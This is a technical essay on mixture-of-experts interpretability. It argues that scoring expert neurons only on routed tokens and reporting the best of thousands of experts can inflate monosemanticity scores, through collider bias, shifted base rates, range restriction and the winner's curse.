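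An expert can also lose tokens on which it scores very high, if enough other experts score higher. In a close analogy from Downey, a made-up college admits students with a total SAT score of at least 1,200 but loses those with 1,300 or more to better colleges. Among the 142 students who remain, the correlation between mathematics and verbal scores is −0.84, far stronger than the −0.34 at the more selective college. In the example with A and B, if every token with both features went to other experts, the correlation among routed tokens would be exactly −1. It is unclear how often this happens in real models.

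### What real routers select on

Collider bias is strong only if each expert serves a small number of unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues provide evidence that experts serve unrelated features, though apparently not a small number.

They studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature raised the routing margin, then ranked the features by how much greater this effect was on tokens routed to that expert than on other tokens. They generated a description of each expert's top 20 features and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

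An expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster if the expert handles a single domain, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features are a random assortment. The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components. The paper calls this "superposed specialisation", by analogy with superposition in neurons.

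The exact cluster counts depend on debatable choices. Each feature was assigned to at most one expert, so experts that share a domain each get only some of its features and fill their remaining places with others. That could make experts look more varied than they are. The counts also come from only one late layer in each model. Even so, the average of about 11 clusters is well above one.

A separate test on 10 million tokens supports the same conclusion. The authors compared the sources of each gpt-oss-20b expert's tokens with the make-up of the Pile, whose 16 tested parts include scientific papers, legal texts and code. Most experts received text from each source in roughly the same proportion as the whole corpus, but a few received far more from one source than its share of the corpus. This is evidence against experts specializing in broad subjects, though an expert specializing in a syntactic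 pattern could produce the same result.

Many unrelated features per expert means many causes of selection, which dilutes the bias. If the router selects on any one of several independent features, each with frequency p, and sends a share π of all tokens to the expert, the correlation between any two of the features among routed tokens is

−p(1 − π) / (π − p).

The table shows this for 11 features, close to the number of clusters Lasy and colleagues found, and for 45, the number of features they used to describe each expert. It also includes a case where two features dominate.

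| The expert runs on tokens with | Share routed | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 19% | −0.90 |
| A or B, each in 45% of routed tokens, or a rarer feature | 12.5% | −0.72 |
| Any of 11 equally common features | 12.5% | −0.09 |
| Any of 45 equally common features | 12.5% | −0.02 |

Selection in real models is also less strict than in this table. Lasy and colleagues gave their labelling model examples where a feature was active and the expert ran, and others where the same feature was active but the expert did not run. They also trained classifiers to predict routing in gpt-oss-20b, which in layer 20 averaged an F1 of 0.28 using only the strongest feature on each token and 0.79 using 128 features. The router's decision therefore seems to depend on many features, and the spurious correlation between any particular pair is probably small for most experts.

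A probe with many neurons could still add up these weak correlations. Suppose there are 11 equally common features and a perfect neuron for each of the ten features other than A. If none of the ten neurons fires, A must be present. A probe using those ten neurons would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.94, without any neuron for A. But this requires at least ten neurons, and Herbst and colleagues found the widest gap between MoE and dense models at k = 1. Diluted collider bias is therefore a poor explanation for their main result, although scores close to 1.00 leave little room for a wide gap at larger k. Strong collider bias at k = 1 would require experts dominated by two or three features, and taking the best of thousands of experts might favour such experts.

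Lasy and colleagues also tested the expert-labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back* on examples not limited to each expert's strongest contributions. Only 15% of the text windows contained a token routed to the expert, and the scorer had to find a match in context. The labels had an average F1 of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of experts had labels so narrow that they scored zero. The RouterInterp labels, which list an expert's features one by one, scored 0.49 and 0.60. None of these scores can be compared with the original scores above 0.8, because always answering "active" gives 0.67 on the original test and 0.26 on the new one. But one would expect narrow labels if an expert serves a union of features and its strongest snippets come mainly from one of them.

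### Routing as geometry

The router may not select on named features at all. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. They proved a bound on how far apart the scores can be and checked it on pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five models. Similar hidden states led to similar scores, but dissimilar ones sometimes did too. Their abstract calls hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage, but these results support only "sufficient". The results are also compatible with superposed specialisation, since they show that one expert can receive tokens with little in common.

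In this picture, a direction in the hidden state causes selection. A concept matters to the extent that its direction overlaps with the one the router uses for that expert, and the overlap can change with depth. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" goes to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, but in later layers it goes to increasingly different ones. In some of the last layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activate nearly identical experts while the model processes them as input. Topic can hardly cause selection in those layers, so it could not contribute to collider bias there. The routing is less similar without the model's chat formatting, and Wang and colleagues did not find comparable similarity in a version of ERNIE-4.5 they tested.

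*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* gives a further reason to expect weak collider bias for simple concepts. It splits each layer's hidden state into a part that drives routing and a part that has no effect on it. Across six MoE architectures, surface features such as language, token identity and position were in the second part. Many of the 58 probing concepts are also surface features. These concepts could still be correlated with whatever drives routing, and other researchers have found that token identity strongly predicts which experts run.

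Training may also push unrelated features into the same expert. Lasy and colleagues suggest that features interfere little when they share an expert but rarely occur together. Selection would make such features look even more strongly opposed than the independent features in the worked examples. Lasy and colleagues also attribute this grouping to load balancing, the training penalty for using experts unevenly. If a batch contains only a few subjects, the penalty forces the router to spread each subject over many experts. That explanation is less convincing for OLMoE, whose training batches contained 4 million tokens.

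Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, load balancing makes the router insensitive to any direction shared by all tokens. They saw signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load without an added penalty. Where this happens, features common to nearly all text would no longer affect selection, which would depend instead on the features that distinguish tokens.

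### Cases where the filter does not flatter the neuron

If the router selects on a single concept, there is no collider. Suppose an expert runs on 80% of LaTeX tokens and 3% of all other tokens, regardless of what else they contain. The factor r_11 r_00 / (r_10 r_01) is then 0.8 × 0.03 / (0.8 × 0.03) = 1, so LaTeX is as strongly associated with any other feature among the routed tokens as it is among all tokens. Walter (1980), in *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies*, reached a similar conclusion about hospitals, where the bias may be negligible if the risk factor does not itself directly cause hospitalisation. The filter can still change the base rate and remove false alarms on unrouted tokens, as it did for the LaTeX neuron in the opening example, but neither effect is collider bias.

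Selection can also make a polysemantic neuron look worse. In the strict example, a neuron that fires on both A and B detects A fairly well over all tokens. It fires on every A token and on only 900 of the 9,000 others, for an AUC of 0.95. But it fires on every routed token, because the router used the same information to choose them. Among those tokens, its AUC falls to 0.5, and a probe can't use it to detect A.

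## How the choice of tokens moves each metric

Scoring an expert only on the tokens routed to it can distort a score even when just one concept is involved, whereas collider bias requires at least two features that affect routing. The filter changes how common the concept is in the sample and which tokens with and without the concept remain. These selection effects can raise or lower a score depending on the metric, but unlike collider bias, they don't make unrelated features look related.

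The invented LaTeX neuron from the opening example shows how much the metric matters. The table compares the neuron's scores on the expert's 625 routed tokens with its scores on all 10,000 tokens, using either gated activations (zero on unrouted tokens) or forced activations (computed by running the expert on every token).

| Score | Routed tokens | All tokens, gated | All tokens, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
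| F1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with LaTeX | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The routed-token score is higher than the forced-activation score in every row. Compared with gated activations, the filter raises F1 and AUC, lowers accuracy, and leaves precision and correlation about the same. Accuracy falls because a neuron that is usually inactive classifies most non-LaTeX tokens correctly, and these make up 95% of all tokens but only 36% of routed tokens.

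### Base rates and F1

A probe that predicts "yes" for every token has perfect recall, and its precision equals the base rate b, the share of tokens that carry the concept. Its F1 is therefore 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.667 at a base rate of 0.5, 0.824 at 0.7 and 0.947 at 0.9. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that predicting "yes" for everything maximises expected F1 when a classifier gives every example the same score.

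Herbst and colleagues' samples start with a base rate of 0.5, but keeping only the tokens routed to an expert can change it a lot. Suppose an expert receives 20% of a concept's tokens and 2% of the others. It gets 500 of 2,500 positives and 50 of 2,500 negatives, for a base rate of 0.91. Always predicting "yes" then gives an F1 of 0.952 without using any neuron. A logistic regression would normally learn this rule if its neurons were uninformative, since it predicts "yes" whenever it estimates a probability above 0.5.

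If a sample is balanced before filtering and a concept's tokens are m times as likely as other tokens to reach the expert, a probe that always predicts "yes" scores 2m/(1 + 2m) on the filtered sample. That is 0.80 for m = 2 and 0.91 for m = 5. Because this probe ignores its neurons, its score is the same for every k. A lopsided sample can therefore produce the flat curve from k = 1 to k = 64 that usually suggests a dedicated neuron.

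This can happen even with a good neuron. In a balanced sample for the LaTeX neuron, its expert receives 2,000 of the 2,500 LaTeX tokens and about 59 of the others. Predicting LaTeX whenever the neuron fires scores 0.95. But 78% of the routed tokens on which the neuron is silent are also LaTeX, so a logistic regression would predict LaTeX for every routed token and score 0.985. That score would not depend on the neuron's activations, so it could not measure how well the neuron detects LaTeX.

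The base rate also affects probes that do use their neurons. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets out the algebra, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + false-alarm rate × (1 − b)/b).

If a neuron's recall stays at 0.90 and its false-alarm rate at 0.15, its F1 score still rises from 0.38 at a base rate of 0.05 to 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.94 at 0.91.

The base rate can also fall. An expert that receives 2% of a concept's tokens and 20% of the others has a base rate of 0.09. If its neurons were uninformative, a logistic regression on them would predict "no" for every token, for an F1 of 0. Herbst and colleagues report only the best expert for each concept, so such experts have little effect on their results.

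Sparser routing leaves room for more inflation. An average Qwen3-30B-A3B expert receives 6.25% of all tokens. If a concept is rare, the expert must also receive about 6.25% of the tokens without the concept, so tokens with the concept can be at most 16 times as likely to reach the expert. At that limit, always predicting "yes" scores 0.97. The limit is 8 times in OLMoE, where the score is 0.94, and 4 times in Mixtral, where it is 0.89.

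These illustrative limits rise as routing gets sparser, like the scores Herbst and colleagues report, and they fall in nearly the same range of 0.90 to 1.00. This similarity doesn't show that base rates caused the trend. Few experts are likely to receive every token that carries a concept, and many of the 58 concepts, such as nouns, aren't rare. But an expert with a below-average load could exceed its model's limit, and Herbst and colleagues don't report the base rates needed to test this explanation.

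### Lost recall

In the example with 20% and 2%, the expert never receives 2,000 of the 2,500 tokens that carry the concept. A routed-token score doesn't count them as misses because the filter has already removed them. If we keep all 5,000 tokens and predict "yes" only for those routed to the expert, precision is still 0.91, but recall falls to 0.20, which lowers F1 from 0.952 to 0.328.

With gated activations, a neuron's recall over all tokens is its recall on routed tokens multiplied by the share of the concept's tokens that reach its expert. Even a perfect neuron in this expert could not score above 0.33. If a concept has no effect on routing, an average Qwen3 expert receives 6.25% of the concept's tokens, so the highest possible F1 is 0.12.

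Such a neuron never fires on anything else, so it would be odd to call it polysemantic. The concept is divided among experts, perhaps with a separate neuron for it in each. The lost recall matters to someone who wants to find all the LaTeX in a text by monitoring one neuron, but it matters less to someone asking whether the neuron has a single meaning. F1 combines the two questions because it is computed from both precision and recall.

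Something similar happens in dense models, which have no router. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied features that sparse autoencoders had learned from one such model, Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated it and asked for 10 similar ones. They then measured the feature's sensitivity, meaning how many of the new passages activated it.

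Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages meant to imitate their real examples, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain this, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

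Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can replace a general one. For example, a "math" feature doesn't fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead. MoE layers divide tokens among experts by design, so gaps in recall might be even larger there, and a high score on the examples that activate a neuron would not reveal them.

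### Restricted range

A concept can also vary in strength instead of being either present or absent, like how technical a passage is. If the router sends an expert only the most technical passages, those passages differ little in how technical they are, while the neuron is as noisy as before. The correlation between its activation and the concept therefore falls, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

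The standard formula for this is

ρ' = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²),

where ρ is the correlation over all tokens, ρ' is the correlation among routed tokens, and u is the concept's standard deviation after selection divided by its standard deviation before. If the concept's strength follows a normal distribution and the router selects the top 6.25% of tokens, u is 0.38, and a correlation of 0.80 falls to about 0.45. It falls to 0.49 if the router selects 12.5% of tokens and to 0.55 if it selects 25%. By this metric, sparser routing would make neurons look worse, which is the opposite of the trend in F1.

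Range restriction is a familiar problem in university admissions, where researchers can compare test scores with later grades only for admitted students. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) warns that the selection process influences such correlations as much as the test's real predictive power does. The effect also appears in measurements of audio quality, where *Beyond Correlation* (2024) found that splitting speech recordings into groups by listener rating lowered the correlation between the ratings and an automatic quality score.

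The formula assumes a linear relationship with equally large errors at every level. *Predictive validities* (2009) criticises test researchers for rarely checking such assumptions. A neuron that is near zero on most tokens probably violates them, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The filter can also widen a concept's range. In the opening example, LaTeX makes up 5% of all tokens but 64% of the routed ones, so its standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.48 and u is 2.2. For forced activations, the formula then predicts that the correlation will rise from 0.41 to about 0.70. The correlation on routed tokens is higher than that, at 0.82, because the filter also removed nearly all of the neuron's false alarms.

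AUC can fall for much the same reason. If a researcher labels the stronger half of the routed tokens as carrying the concept and all other tokens as negatives, the neuron with a correlation of 0.80 has an AUC of about 0.95 over all tokens, since most negatives have little or nothing of the concept. Among the routed tokens, the top 6.25%, its AUC is only about 0.69, because the remaining negatives all fall just below the cutoff.

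The advice to use AUC when base rates differ applies only if the mix of examples within each class stays the same. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives this advice, and *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the base rate, while precision does. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) makes the condition explicit by changing the size of each class while keeping the proportions of its errors fixed. A router doesn't keep those proportions fixed, because it selects particular kinds of positives and negatives.

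A small change in the sample of tokens can move a score in either direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested published sparse autoencoders for the dense model Qwen3-8B by measuring how much of the variance in the model's activations they failed to reproduce. When they left out the 0.8% of tokens with by far the largest activations, the unexplained share in layer 7 fell from 102% to 24%. (A figure above 100% is worse than always guessing the average.) In layer 30, it rose from 7% to 28%.

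The extreme tokens contributed most of the variance in both layers. The autoencoder reproduced them badly in layer 7 and well in layer 30, so removing them improved the layer 7 score and worsened the layer 30 score. The autoencoders' developers had filtered out very large activations, so the bad layer 7 result on the full sample is less surprising. The routed-token filter removes far more than 0.8% of tokens.

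### Which negatives remain

Filtering can also hide polysemanticity directly. In the opening example, it removes 1,485 of the LaTeX neuron's 1,500 false alarms, including those on chess moves. In a dense layer, all 1,500 would count against the same neuron.

This effect may be smaller in the actual study, because the dense models weren't tested on every kind of text either. Herbst and colleagues took their LaTeX concepts from the Pile's scientific papers and their code concepts from its GitHub repositories. If the negatives came from the same places, a dense neuron that fires on both LaTeX and chess moves would also look monosemantic, because the test data for LaTeX would contain no chess moves. The filter could still remove false alarms within scientific papers, for instance on author names or chemical formulas.

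The opposite problem occurs if the router removes the easy negatives, as when an expert receives only mathematical prose. A neuron that responds to mathematics in general would detect LaTeX well in ordinary text, but it could not distinguish LaTeX from the rest of that expert's tokens.

### Negatives in labelling tests

Tests of automatic labels usually fix the number of positives and negatives, so the base rate can't inflate the scores. The source of the negatives still matters. Herbst and colleagues used 10 of each and took the negatives from other experts in the same layer.

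An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX might be given the overly broad label "mathematical text", which fits all 10 positives. If the 10 negatives come from other experts' passages, and 5% of those passages are mathematical, the label also fits half a negative on average, and its F1 is about 0.98. The negatives could instead be passages that the router sent to this expert but on which it contributed little. If 80% of those are mathematical, the same label fits eight negatives and its F1 is 0.71, barely better than the 0.67 for always answering "yes".

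Negatives from other experts therefore tend to be too easy to test whether a label captures exactly what an expert does, although some will be difficult if neighbouring experts have similar roles. In three of the five failures that Herbst and colleagues analyse, the scorer made no false alarms but found only one to three of the positives, which was less than a third of them. All three labels were too narrow. An overly broad label would be less likely to appear among the failures.

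Ten negatives are too few to reliably reveal rare false alarms, even if they are a fair mix. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical sparse autoencoder feature activates on under 0.01% of the relevant passages. A label that wrongly fits 1% of the other passages would usually fit none of the ten negatives, but in ordinary text it would produce at least a hundred false alarms for each correct match. This is less of a problem for whole experts, which run on a much larger share of tokens.

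Newer tests include harder negatives. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses 20 positives, 10 passages on which the feature is completely inactive, and 10 near misses.

The way researchers prepare the examples can even make the label unnecessary. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a label. The positive passages usually had the feature's strongest activation at the centre. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" if the central token was marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives) of 0.98, while the language models that had read the labels averaged 0.84. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counted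 the marks did almost as well.

There is little evidence that the models used this shortcut. They rarely followed the central mark in the few cases where it disagreed with the right answer. In a related test, where a model predicts activations from a label, average scores fell from 0.48 on the stored passages to 0.33 on more natural ones, and 44 of 49 features scored lower. But the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The two sets also differed in passage length and in their share of inactive passages, so the central position may not explain the whole drop.

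Chen's results suggest that biased samples may do little harm when every feature gets the same kind of sample and the researcher only wants to rank the features. But the comparison of MoE and dense models uses the level of scores from two different kinds of sample, so a bias in the level directly biases the result.

The sample can also determine which features get a score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) makes this point about the choice of text corpus. Similarly, an expert that receives no tokens with a concept can't have an F1 score for that concept, regardless of how its neurons would respond to such tokens.

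### The direction for each metric

A metric that works well on a full sample may still fail on a selected one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics by either removing half of a neuron's positive concept labels or adding as many false ones. A reliable metric's score should drop in both cases. F1 and correlation passed, while accuracy and AUC failed, mostly when the concept was rare. But correlation also failed when the neuron's strongest activations made up half of the sample. Adding false labels then noticeably lowered the correlation score for only 60% of real neurons, compared with over 99% in the full sample.

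The table lists when scoring a neuron only on the tokens routed to its expert raises or lowers each metric, compared with scoring it on all tokens. Top-example purity is the share of a neuron's strongest activations that carry the concept. For label detection, which uses fixed numbers of positives and negatives, the table shows how the source of the negatives affects the score.

| Metric | Higher when | Lower when |
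|---|---|---|
| F1 | The concept becomes more common in the sample, or the neuron's errors are mostly on unrouted tokens | The concept becomes rarer, or the remaining negatives are near misses |
| Accuracy | One class comes to dominate the sample, or the neuron's errors are mostly on unrouted tokens | A rare concept becomes common, so a silent neuron is no longer usually right |
| AUC | The neuron's misses or false alarms are mostly on unrouted tokens | The remaining negatives closely resemble the positives |
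| Correlation | The concept varies more, as when a rare one becomes common | The concept varies less, as when only its strongest examples remain |
| Top-example purity | The neuron's strongest forced activations include unrelated unrouted tokens | The neuron's strongest forced activations on the concept are on unrouted tokens |
| Label detection | The negatives come from unrelated experts | The negatives come from the same expert |

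With gated activations, scoring only on routed tokens doesn't change top-example purity, because a neuron's strongest activations are all on routed tokens. Purity therefore doesn't measure how the neuron would respond to tokens that aren't routed to its expert, even though it looks robust.

### One neuron, three meanings

Top examples have misled researchers before. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early dense language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have concluded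 that the neuron had a single clear meaning.

The researchers studied 25 randomly chosen neurons with four datasets and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also measured how the frequency of particular words changed as a neuron's activation increased. The frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four.

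Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrowness of each dataset. A linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from, so the datasets occupied different regions of BERT's activation space. Nearby sentences in that space tend to be similar, so the top sentences from one dataset often share a pattern whatever the neuron represents. Random directions produced patterns about as often as real neurons did (82% versus 80%).

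An expert's routed tokens could easily produce the same illusion. A linear router sends similar hidden states to the same experts, so an expert's top examples may look consistent for reasons unrelated to its neurons. The parallel isn't exact, because the BERT "neurons" were entries in a vector that represents a whole sentence, not neurons inside a feed-forward layer. Herbst and colleagues' probes also use predefined concepts instead of top examples, so the warning applies more directly to their expert labels than to the probes.

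Examples with weaker activations can reveal patterns that the top examples don't show. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained an image classifier on shapes, with squares appearing more often on the left than elsewhere. The six images that most strongly activated the output for "square" were all large squares, in no particular position. But of six images with mid-range activations, three showed other shapes on the left, which revealed that the classifier was also using position.

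Researchers can do the same with labels for language-model features. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* takes five positives from each of four activation bands, which range from just above the threshold to the feature's maximum. For an expert neuron, even this sampling would cover only tokens routed to its expert, unless the researcher also ran the expert on the other tokens.

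## Choosing the best expert among thousands

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the score of the best expert in the whole model. This can favour MoE models even if the token filter leaves every expert's score correct on average, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck.

### The winner's curse

Suppose two experts both have a true accuracy of 0.80, and each is equally likely to score 0.75 or 0.85 on a small test. The better of the two scores is 0.85 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.825, which overstates the true accuracy by 0.025. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It grows with more candidates and with noisier scores.

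In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would therefore have gained several places by chance.

How much selection inflates the best score depends heavily on the size of the test set. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. With 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on separate items, while with 256 the gap was only 1 to 5 points. The models wrote only four candidates per round, but the same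 items were reused for many rounds.

### Counting the candidates

An MoE model has far more experts than a dense model has layers, and the token filter leaves each expert with a much smaller test set. The table gives the numbers for three of the MoE models and one dense model, assuming the router spreads tokens evenly. The last column is an illustrative calculation that assumes every candidate has a true accuracy of 0.80 and makes independent errors. It uses accuracy rather than F1 so that the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution.

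| Model | Share of tokens each candidate receives | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts | 78 | 0.95 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 16 × 64 = 1,024 experts | 156 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 32 × 8 = 256 experts | 313 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 100% | 36 layers | 1,250 | 0.82 |

So the Qwen3 MoE model would beat its dense partner by more than 0.1 even if all the experts and layers were equally good.

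Most of this bias depends on the filter, which makes each score less precise by reducing the number of test tokens. Having thousands of candidates adds little bias when the scores are precise. If all 6,144 experts kept the full 1,250 test tokens, the average best score would be 0.84, only slightly above the dense model's. With just 36 candidates and 78 test tokens each, it would be 0.89.

The same calculation also gives a gap that is widest at k = 1. Probes generally become more accurate as they use more neurons, so suppose true accuracy rises from 0.80 at k = 1 to 0.95 at k = 64. With 78 test tokens, an expert with a true accuracy of 0.95 has a 1.8% chance of a perfect score, so about 112 of the 6,144 experts would get one. The MoE model's best score would be 1.00 and the dense model's 0.96, a gap of only 0.04. Herbst and colleagues interpret a wide gap at k = 1 as a sign of monosemantic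 neurons, but small samples and a ceiling at 1.00 can also produce such a gap.

The comparison with the similarly sized OLMo-7B doesn't address this problem, because that model has only 32 layers to choose from, each with 1,250 test tokens. Under the same assumptions, its best score would average 0.82, against 0.90 for OLMoE.

### Why the real bias is probably smaller

The bias arises only if the researchers chose the best expert using the same test tokens that they used for the reported score. If they chose it by its performance on the training tokens, or on a third set, the test score would not have this bias. The paper doesn't make clear which they did. Even if they chose on separate data, the expert's routed tokens would still be unrepresentative of ordinary text. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that nested validation, which separates choosing from scoring, cannot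 repair an unrepresentative sample.

The calculation also exaggerates the bias by treating errors as independent. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router in each of the 48 layers sends every token to eight experts, so 384 experts process each token. If a regular expression mislabels a token, the mistake can affect many of those experts' scores. An error shared equally by all candidates doesn't change which one scores highest. If half of the variance in each score's error is common to all the candidates, the winner's curse shrinks by about 30%. But it shrinks at least as much for dense models, because every dense layer is tested on the same tokens.

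Real experts also differ in quality, so the winner is partly lucky and partly good. In a simplified form of the model that Hu and Tang use, the average amount by which the winner's score overstates its own true score is

κ e² / √(s² + e²),

where e is the standard deviation of the noise in each score, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and κ is the average maximum of that many standard normal draws. For 36 candidates κ is about 2.1, and for 6,144 it is about 3.7. When s is zero, the formula gives κe, the full winner's curse. As s grows, the overstatement shrinks.

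For example, suppose the 6,144 experts have an average true accuracy of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and each has 78 test tokens. The best observed score would be about 0.90, but the expert that achieved it would have a true accuracy of only about 0.76. Another expert in the model would have a higher true accuracy, about 0.82.

The size of the bias therefore depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the winner's own true value from the best true value among all candidates. In this example, the winning score overstates the first by 0.14 and the second by 0.08. The second is closer to what Herbst and colleagues want to estimate, since they say they are comparing upper bounds.

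Two other simplifications could matter. The first is that tokens are spread evenly across experts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a third MoE model, and found that a small group of experts received most of the routing weight across nine subject areas. Routing weight isn't a count of tokens, but many of the remaining experts probably receive fewer tokens than average, which would make the bias worse. Among a thousand experts with a true accuracy of 0.80 and only ten test tokens each, about 107 would get a perfect score by chance. Requiring a minimum number of test tokens per expert would prevent this.

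Small samples also make it harder to train a good probe. An average Qwen3 expert has about 235 training tokens, while a dense layer has 3,750. With so few tokens, the training procedure is more likely to pick the wrong neuron, or to overfit when k is large. This lowers the experts' true scores, which puts the MoE model at a disadvantage.

### Perhaps the best expert really is good

The winner's curse might be negligible if MoE models really do contain excellent experts for particular concepts, as a defender of the study could argue. Suppose one expert has a true accuracy of 0.95 and the other 6,143 have 0.60. The highest score among the others would be about 0.80, so the good expert would nearly always win, and its score would be right on average. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) makes the general point by splitting the winner's score into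 a true advantage and a premium from chance, which is negligible when one candidate is far ahead of the rest.

In an appendix chart, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts within 95% of the best F1. For a single concept and layer, the count reaches roughly 40 of the 128 experts in Qwen3 and 40 of the 64 in OLMoE. In gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral, it sometimes includes nearly every expert in a layer. For concepts with such high counts, at least, the best expert isn't an isolated fluke.

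But the chart doesn't show that the winner's curse is small. Chance is more likely to decide the winner when many experts have similar scores than when one is far ahead. Chance alone can also produce a moderate count. If all 128 experts in a Qwen3 layer had a true accuracy of 0.80 and 78 test tokens, roughly ten of them would get at least 95% of the best score. Counts near 40 suggest that many experts score highly, but this could also happen if the sample were mostly positives, since every expert could then get a high F1 by always predicting "yes".

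Even a perfect measurement of the best expert would not show whether expert neurons are generally less polysemantic. If the dense layers had the same distribution of true accuracies as the experts in the earlier example, with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the best of 36 layers would have a true accuracy of about 0.73, and the best of 6,144 experts about 0.82. More data would not remove this difference, but it would exist only because there are more experts than layers to choose from.

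This example is somewhat unfair to the MoE model, because a dense layer has many more neurons than an expert and so more chances to contain a good one. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million neurons and Qwen3-4B has about 350,000, a ratio of 13 to 1, compared with 171 to 1 when counting experts against dense layers. The extra neurons are an advantage for someone who wants to find a clean LaTeX neuron anywhere in a model, but they don't show that a typical expert neuron is cleaner than a typical dense one.

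### The same mistake in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when choosing which parts of the brain to analyse. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), researchers had done circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it, in a way that could distort the results.

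To show how serious the distortion could be, they used brain recordings from people who had looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two tasks. They used all the data to select small volumes of brain tissue that responded differently between conditions, before splitting the data into training and test sets. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the task from brain activity with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers.

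The training and test split didn't help, because the selection had already used the test data. Similarly, a 75/25 split wouldn't prevent inflated MoE scores if the researchers chose the best expert by its test score.

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the brain tissue using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained statistically significant. So one of the two apparent findings was real, though much weaker than it had looked. They thought the main claims of many of the 57 papers could still be right. The MoE models' lead could likewise be exaggerated but partly real.

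### What this means for the sparsity trend

The winner's curse could also help explain why MoE models with sparser routing scored higher, because these models tend to have more experts and each expert has a smaller test set. In the illustrative calculation, the average best score rises from 0.86 for Mixtral to 0.90 for OLMoE and 0.95 for Qwen3, even though the experts in all three are equally good.

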